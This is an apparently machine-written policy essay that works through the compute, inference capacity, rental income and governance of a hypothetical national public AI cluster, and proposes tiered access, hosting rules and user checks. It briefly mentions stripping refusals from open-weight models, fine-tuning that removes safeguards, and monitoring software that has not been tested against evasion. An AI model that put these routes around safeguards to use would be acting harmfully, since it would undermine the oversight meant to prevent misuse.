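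Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the ruling would cover only the five defendants. Developers in China and American companies that the plaintiffs didn't sue could continue. Congress could write a broader law, and Swenson notes that the Democrats who won control of it in November stress the need to regulate AI. Such a law would also have a better claim to express the public's will, because voters could replace the people who passed it.

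The lawsuit could still help Congress write that law. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Legislators and voters might then learn what the companies knew about the risks, including things no company would volunteer in a consultation.

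## One public computing cluster judged under all four meanings

Suppose a country of 10 million people builds a public cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips, and its minister says the cluster will democratize AI. The size is realistic, given that Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 chips, according to the OECD.

The cluster could train models, answer citizens' questions or earn rent, but each hour of chip time can go to only one of these uses. The figures below are therefore alternatives, and adding them would count the same hours more than once.

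### How much the cluster can compute

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, Nvidia's figure for the H100 at 16-bit precision.
- The chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.
- All 10,000 chips run day and night for 365 days, with no repairs.

The rest is multiplication:

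1. At peak, 10,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP gives 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
2. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 3.96 × 10¹⁸.
3. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the cluster performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

The third assumption is generous. If utilisation were 30% and a tenth of the chips were always out of service, the total would be about 8.4 × 10²⁵, a third lower.

### Development: one large model or a thousand small ones

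If the ministry gave the whole cluster to one user, that user could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 293 days. If it divided the year equally among 1,000 teams, each would get about 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as ten chips for a year. That is enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens twice, so a team could start over if its first run failed.

The table compares these amounts with two legal thresholds and three well-known models. The GPT-4 figure comes from Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The figure for PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, comes from applying the rule of thumb for training to its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens.

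| Training run | FLOP | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equal shares | 1.25 × 10²³ | 9 hours |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 59 days |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 293 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained such a model on free public chips would escape those duties, so the public body that owned the chips would have to set its own conditions.

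A US executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which developers had to report training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also covered clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. The hypothetical cluster is about a tenth as fast, so it would have been too small to report, although a user could have trained a reportable model on it given enough time.

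These thresholds are proxies for danger. Belfield explains that governments can know the size of a training run in advance, but often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. In September 2024, Belfield treated 10²⁶ FLOP as the limit of what anyone had done and expected the threshold to rise so that it covered only a few systems. Developers have since trained much larger models, so a run of that size on the public cluster would be a large project for the country but no longer at the frontier.

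A training run can also stay below a threshold and still produce a very capable system. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold and the revoked American one ignore inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it reasons for longer or tries many answers. If those numbers were right, a user could do the training in three days and spend the rest of the year on inference, and neither threshold would apply.

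The thresholds hardly matter for ordinary research grants. The UK government has offered grants of 200,000 and 1,000,000 chip-hours on its public machines. A million chip-hours on this cluster comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the EU threshold, and the cluster has capacity for 87 such grants a year. Used this way, it would greatly widen participation in AI development. If the minister was promising a national rival to the leading AI companies, the cluster would not deliver one, because it would need four years to repeat a training run that xAI has already finished.

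### Use: a chatbot for 10 million people

Suppose instead that the cluster runs a model for the whole population. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute needed depends on these "active" parameters. As a rule of thumb, inference takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The cluster could then process at most 1.25 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹), or about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year. That is about 60 million tokens per person, or 170,000 a day.

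Real output would be far lower, mainly because of memory. To write a token, the chips must read all the active parameters, which take up 100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 can read that much about 33 times a second. Reaching the upper limit would require about 2,000 tokens a second from each chip, so each read would have to serve some 60 people at once. A provider can do this when demand is high, but long conversations also take up memory and leave room for fewer users.

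Demand is uneven too, and chips that can barely meet it at six in the evening are idle at four in the morning. The total also includes tokens that aren't part of the answers, such as users' prompts and the model's intermediate reasoning.

If inference achieves 10% of peak speed instead of 40%, and half the capacity goes unused because people sleep, each person's allowance falls to about 8 million tokens a year, or 21,000 a day. If nine-tenths of those go on prompts and reasoning, enough remain for about two 1,000-token answers a day. That would be useful to someone who wants help with a form, but someone who wanted an agent that uses a million tokens per run could run it only about eight times a year.

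The ministry could do more good by concentrating the service on the million people with the least access to AI, who would each get ten times as much. It should also compare the cluster with buying subscriptions in bulk, since a government doesn't need to own chips to get more people using AI.

Public ownership also changes who can read the prompts. A citizen who asks a state chatbot how to appeal against a tax bill would tell the state about the dispute. An independent operator and a legal ban on sharing the records would reduce this problem. Without them, a cluster that gives people a useful tool might also give the government an unusually detailed view of their worries.

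### Profits: about $17.50 each

If the ministry rented out all 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would collect about $175 million, or $17.50 per person. Tenants pay for each hour however well they use it, so utilisation doesn't affect this figure.

The $2 figure is an assumption, and recent prices vary a good deal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives one figure for completed rentals and another for advertised prices, and warns against comparing them directly.

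| Price per H100-hour | Gross rent a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | $149 million | $14.90 |
| $2.00 (the assumption) | $175 million | $17.50 |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $206 million | $20.60 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, mid-October 2026) | $240 million | $24.00 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price, mid-October 2026) | $309 million | $30.90 |

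An owner would probably have to accept long contracts at lower prices to sell every hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also reported in late November that rents were falling. So $2 is a cautious but sensible figure for planning.

These sums are rent before costs. Suppose the cluster cost $400 million, lasted five years, and needed $20 million a year for electricity and staff. That would leave $75 million a year, or $7.50 per person. Even before costs, each person's share would be less than one month of a $20 chatbot subscription. The cluster is therefore a poor way to share AI profits. The rent would also come from whoever bid most for the chips, perhaps the same companies whose dominance the minister wanted to reduce.

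### Governance: half a second of computing

A citizens' panel that decided how to use the cluster would need almost no compute, and could do all its reading on paper. If 100 members each read 100,000 tokens of AI-written summaries, generating them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or half a second of the cluster's time.

Yet the panel could change every other figure. If it gave half the hours to researchers, 30% to the chatbot and 20% to paying tenants, researchers would get about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each citizen's upper limit would fall to about 19 million tokens, and the gross rent would be $3.50 per citizen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) calls this way of steering AI "allocation". By deciding who gets compute, a government can speed up the projects it wants and slow down others.

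Whether the panel shares governance depends on whether its decision binds the ministry and on who sits on the panel. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation. One of her principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A panel of scientists who use the cluster would satisfy this principle for disputes about queues, but not for a model that could help someone attack a hospital, because patients would be affected too.

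Even a panel whose decisions were binding would control only this cluster. If it refused to let someone train a dangerous model on public chips, a company could still train the same model elsewhere.

### Four common arguments

People debating a cluster like this tend to use one of four arguments. Each is sound under some meanings of "democratizing AI" and weak under others.

| Argument | Widening use | Widening development | Sharing profits | Sharing governance |
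|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is concentrated, so spread it | Partly; bought-in access may do as well | Yes, below the frontier | Only if the rent reaches people | Only if power over the chips spreads too |
| Outsiders with compute make AI safer | A little, when users report faults | Yes, if they can reach the models that matter | No | Yes, if their findings can change a decision |
| More compute spreads danger | Depends on the host's safeguards | Yes, for very large allocations | No | No, though a panel could loosen the limits |
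| Restricting compute is undemocratic | Only if "democratic" means "accessible" | The same | Only if it cuts people's income | Yes, if those affected had no say |

### "Compute is concentrated, so spread it"

This argument assumes that a lack of chips holds people back, and that the chips on offer are enough to change that. Both can easily be true for the 1,000 teams. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) describes control of large-scale compute as a critical factor in who can take part in AI development, and a team with ten chips can take part.

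The public cluster would let more people build things, but it wouldn't make the largest companies much less dominant. Its entire capacity is 0.6% of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

The assumption that chips are researchers' main shortage also needs checking. In *Future of Compute Review* (2022), a submission to a British government review, Heim and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked whether it would be better to give academics money. At $2 an hour, each team's share of the cluster is worth about $175,000, and a team that already has enough chips might prefer to hire an engineer. Heim and Anderljung also give reasons for providing compute directly. Some universities make compute hard to buy, and a national fund could negotiate a better price than a thousand separate teams. A government could settle the question fairly cheaply by offering some applicants a choice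 between money and compute and seeing which they take.

Spreading chips between countries is harder because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, many poorer countries don't yet have the electricity or the specialists for a large data centre. They suggest a quicker measure, which is to reserve part of existing capacity at a subsidised price. If the hypothetical country reserved a tenth of its cluster for researchers in poorer countries, 100 teams there could each get the same share as one of its own teams. Those teams could start this year, though they would depend on the host country's goodwill.

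### "Outsiders with compute make AI safer"

*Future of compute review*, another submission to the British review, argues that giving academics more compute would improve the scrutiny and accountability of commercial AI. That is plausible, but it assumes that outsiders can and will examine the models that matter, and that somebody will act on what they find.

Compute is often the smallest obstacle. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), which advised the American government on its plan for public compute, estimates the cost of running a study that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The study probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts, with about 20 tokens in each prompt and each answer. At OpenAI's price at the time, that would have cost around $24.

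Testing agents takes more compute but is still inexpensive. A thousand tests of a million tokens each, on the model with 100 billion active parameters, would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 140 chip-hours, or $280, and about $1,100 if inference runs at a quarter of the assumed efficiency. For such a test, a safety researcher most needs permission to run it and an account that the company won't close when the results are embarrassing, and a public cluster provides neither.

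The cluster would help much more with research that involves training models. To find out how a certain kind of data makes models deceptive, a group might train 100 small models on different mixtures of data. Training them at 6 × 10²² FLOP each would use about 5% of the cluster's annual compute, which few universities could pay for themselves.

Most academics with compute won't work on safety, and some may add to the risk. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of subsidised researchers to do beneficial work, but warn that poorly overseen public science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. They suggest steering compute towards defensive technologies. Britain has begun to do something similar. Its new allocation model for public compute includes a share for the AI Security Institute, according to techUK, a trade association. Reserving a share supports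 the safety argument better than hoping that outsiders will be careful.

### "More compute spreads danger"

Here the risk depends more on the size of each allocation than on the size of the cluster. By the marginal-risk test, the 1,000 grants would add little risk, because anyone with $175,000 can rent as much computing as one grant provides. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million at the same rate, so giving one user the whole cluster could create a danger that ordinary grants would not.

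The argument has an important exception in biology. Heim and Anderljung describe how scientists had an AI system for designing medicines search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced several that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Specialist models like this can need far less compute than a language model, so a size limit that looks cautious for chatbots could miss them.

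Refusing to build the cluster would only delay the danger. Sastry and colleagues expect the cost of any given capability to keep falling until people can reach it on hardware that nobody can sensibly regulate. Costs can fall quickly. Heim and Anderljung put the cost of training PaLM at $9 million to $23 million, but the same compute now costs about $3.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A country that limits compute should therefore use the time it gains to build defences. The cluster could help, for example by giving hospitals free inference to find flaws in their own software.

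The argument mostly fails under the other two meanings. Neither a $17.50 dividend nor a panel that discusses the allocation gives anyone a dangerous capability.

### "Restricting compute is undemocratic"

Any limit on compute leaves some people with less access than they wanted, but this makes the limit undemocratic only if "democratic" means "accessible". As Seger and colleagues argue, the public can choose to restrict access, so it matters who set the limit.

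The complaint is strongest when a restriction gives a few officials great power. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most of the leading manufacturers' advanced chips and release them gradually. In one of their examples, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the rest back for at least six months. This could slow AI development while safety research catches up, but it would also let the officials in charge decide how fast a whole industry could move. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

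When the United States uses export controls to stop a country from buying advanced chips, the people of that country have no vote on the decision. There may be good security reasons for the policy, but its supporters can't claim that the people it restricts agreed to it.

Limits on the public cluster are much easier to defend. The country's voters paid for the chips, and their parliament can change the rules. A researcher who doesn't get a grant can still rent chips elsewhere. The complaint would be stronger if the ministry refused an applicant for criticising the government, and a right of appeal would guard against that.

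### Size limits for each user

In both submissions, Heim and Anderljung recommended that a public compute programme use tiered access, with more checks for people who want more compute. A small project would only have to provide a description, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks. A very large one would face an extended review, outside audits or attempts to make the model misbehave, and rules about publication. The table applies this to the hypothetical cluster. The boundaries and the middle tier are illustrative.

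| Allocation | Share of the cluster's year | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 1% | A project description, a code of conduct and spot checks |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 1–8% | The same, plus a risk review and a plan for releasing the model |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 8% | The same, plus an outside audit before anyone else gets the weights |

All 1,000 teams would be in the lowest tier, so researchers would hardly notice the system. The single user with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be in the highest. These checks make the case for the cluster as a way to widen development much stronger, because nearly all the benefit is in the lowest tier and most of the added danger is in the highest.

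Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the proposal's boundaries as a fraction of the largest training runs of the day, but this would now make them too loose. A limit of one tenth would have risen 200-fold, from 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022 (based on PaLM) to 5 × 10²⁵ now (based on Grok 4), even though a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. A fixed limit is safer, provided that a regulator reviews it every year and raises it only when tests of recent models justify that. Biology projects should get a risk review regardless of size.

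### Hosted models in place of raw chips

A user with direct access to the chips can load any open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it without supervision. Heim and Anderljung wanted the American programme to host models itself, let researchers use their compute budgets to query them, and watch for suspicious activity. They also wanted the platform to support fine-tuning and research into how models work internally.

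Hosting is clearly better for widening use, since few people who want help writing a letter want to manage computing hardware. For widening development, it is only a partial substitute, because researchers can adapt and study the models on offer but can't train new ones. Fine-tuning remains a risk on a hosted platform. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that it can remove the safeguards inside a model, though the platform's own controls can survive. For example, the host could still notice a large number of requests about pathogens and close the account.

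Heim and Anderljung based their advice on a prediction that private developers would become less willing to let people download their models. The prediction was half right, since the most capable models are still mostly closed, but open-weight models now trail them by only months. Hosting is therefore less necessary for research than it looked in 2022. It also prevents less misuse, because someone the platform turns away may be able to download something nearly as good. Hosting is still worthwhile when the public cluster offers a model that nobody can download.

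### Checks on users

The operators of a public cluster know more about their users than most cloud companies do, because users have to apply for access. The operators can confirm that a university employs an applicant, ask for the name of the person responsible for the project, and refuse to let strangers share the account.

The cluster's operator can also see how much computing each user consumes. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates billing records, which show chip-hours and how the chips are connected, as ready to use today. Software that monitors signals such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, without reading users' data. Nobody has properly tested it against users trying to hide what they are doing, so it is better suited to catching ordinary rule-breaking than determined evasion.

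The operator should count allocations across teams as well as within them, because about 80 of the 1,000 teams could pool their shares and reach the EU threshold while each appeared to be running a small project. Good checks ensure that public money doesn't pay for the worst projects, but a user whom the cluster rejects can still run the project by splitting the work among several commercial providers.

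### Rules on releasing weights

The ministry should decide what happens to a model's weights before anyone trains it, because it can't reverse a release. Heim and Anderljung proposed that academics who train models with public compute could share them through the hosted platform, where others could build on the models without downloading the weights. Hosted access is a sensible starting point for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. If an audit finds that the model adds little danger, the ministry can release the weights later.

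For small models, the better rule is often to require open release. The public paid for the work, and a speech recogniser for a minority language does the most good when anyone can copy it. Sastry and colleagues mention requiring developers to open-source technologies they build with subsidised compute if those technologies help defenders much more than attackers. The cluster therefore needs different rules for small and large models.

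The rule on weights also affects who benefits from the cluster. If a start-up can train a model on free chips, keep the weights and sell access, the public has paid for a private asset. The ministry could ask for shares or a royalty in return, which would give the public more of the profit from AI than charging rent for a few hours on the chips.

### Who allocates the hours

*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) criticized the finished British review for lacking adequate plans for responsible use, and asked again for tiered access. Heim, Anderljung and Sastry all signed the response, and Heim and Anderljung were also among Sastry's co-authors in 2024. The proposal has thoughtful supporters, but because they overlap, it has less independent backing than the number of documents suggests.

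Since then, Britain has built its clusters and chosen criteria for sharing them. Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies, judges companies' applications on four points: strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. None of these covers misuse, so a dangerous project could score well on all four. For smaller requests, UKRI, the national research funder, promises a light-touch review and access within two weeks. This is less of a worry, because a light review suits small grants and is what Heim and Anderljung recommended for them.

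In the hypothetical country, the minister could divide up the allocation decisions. Parliament would set the size limits and the rules on weights, which should be hard to change. A citizens' panel would decide how to divide the year's computing time among research, public services and rental, and the ministry would have to follow its decision. Scientists would then rank the research proposals, since they are the best judges of whether an experiment is likely to work. Under that arrangement, the public would share in governing the cluster. If the minister could overrule the panel at will, the cluster would still let more people develop AI, but the public would have no more power over it than over any other government laboratory.
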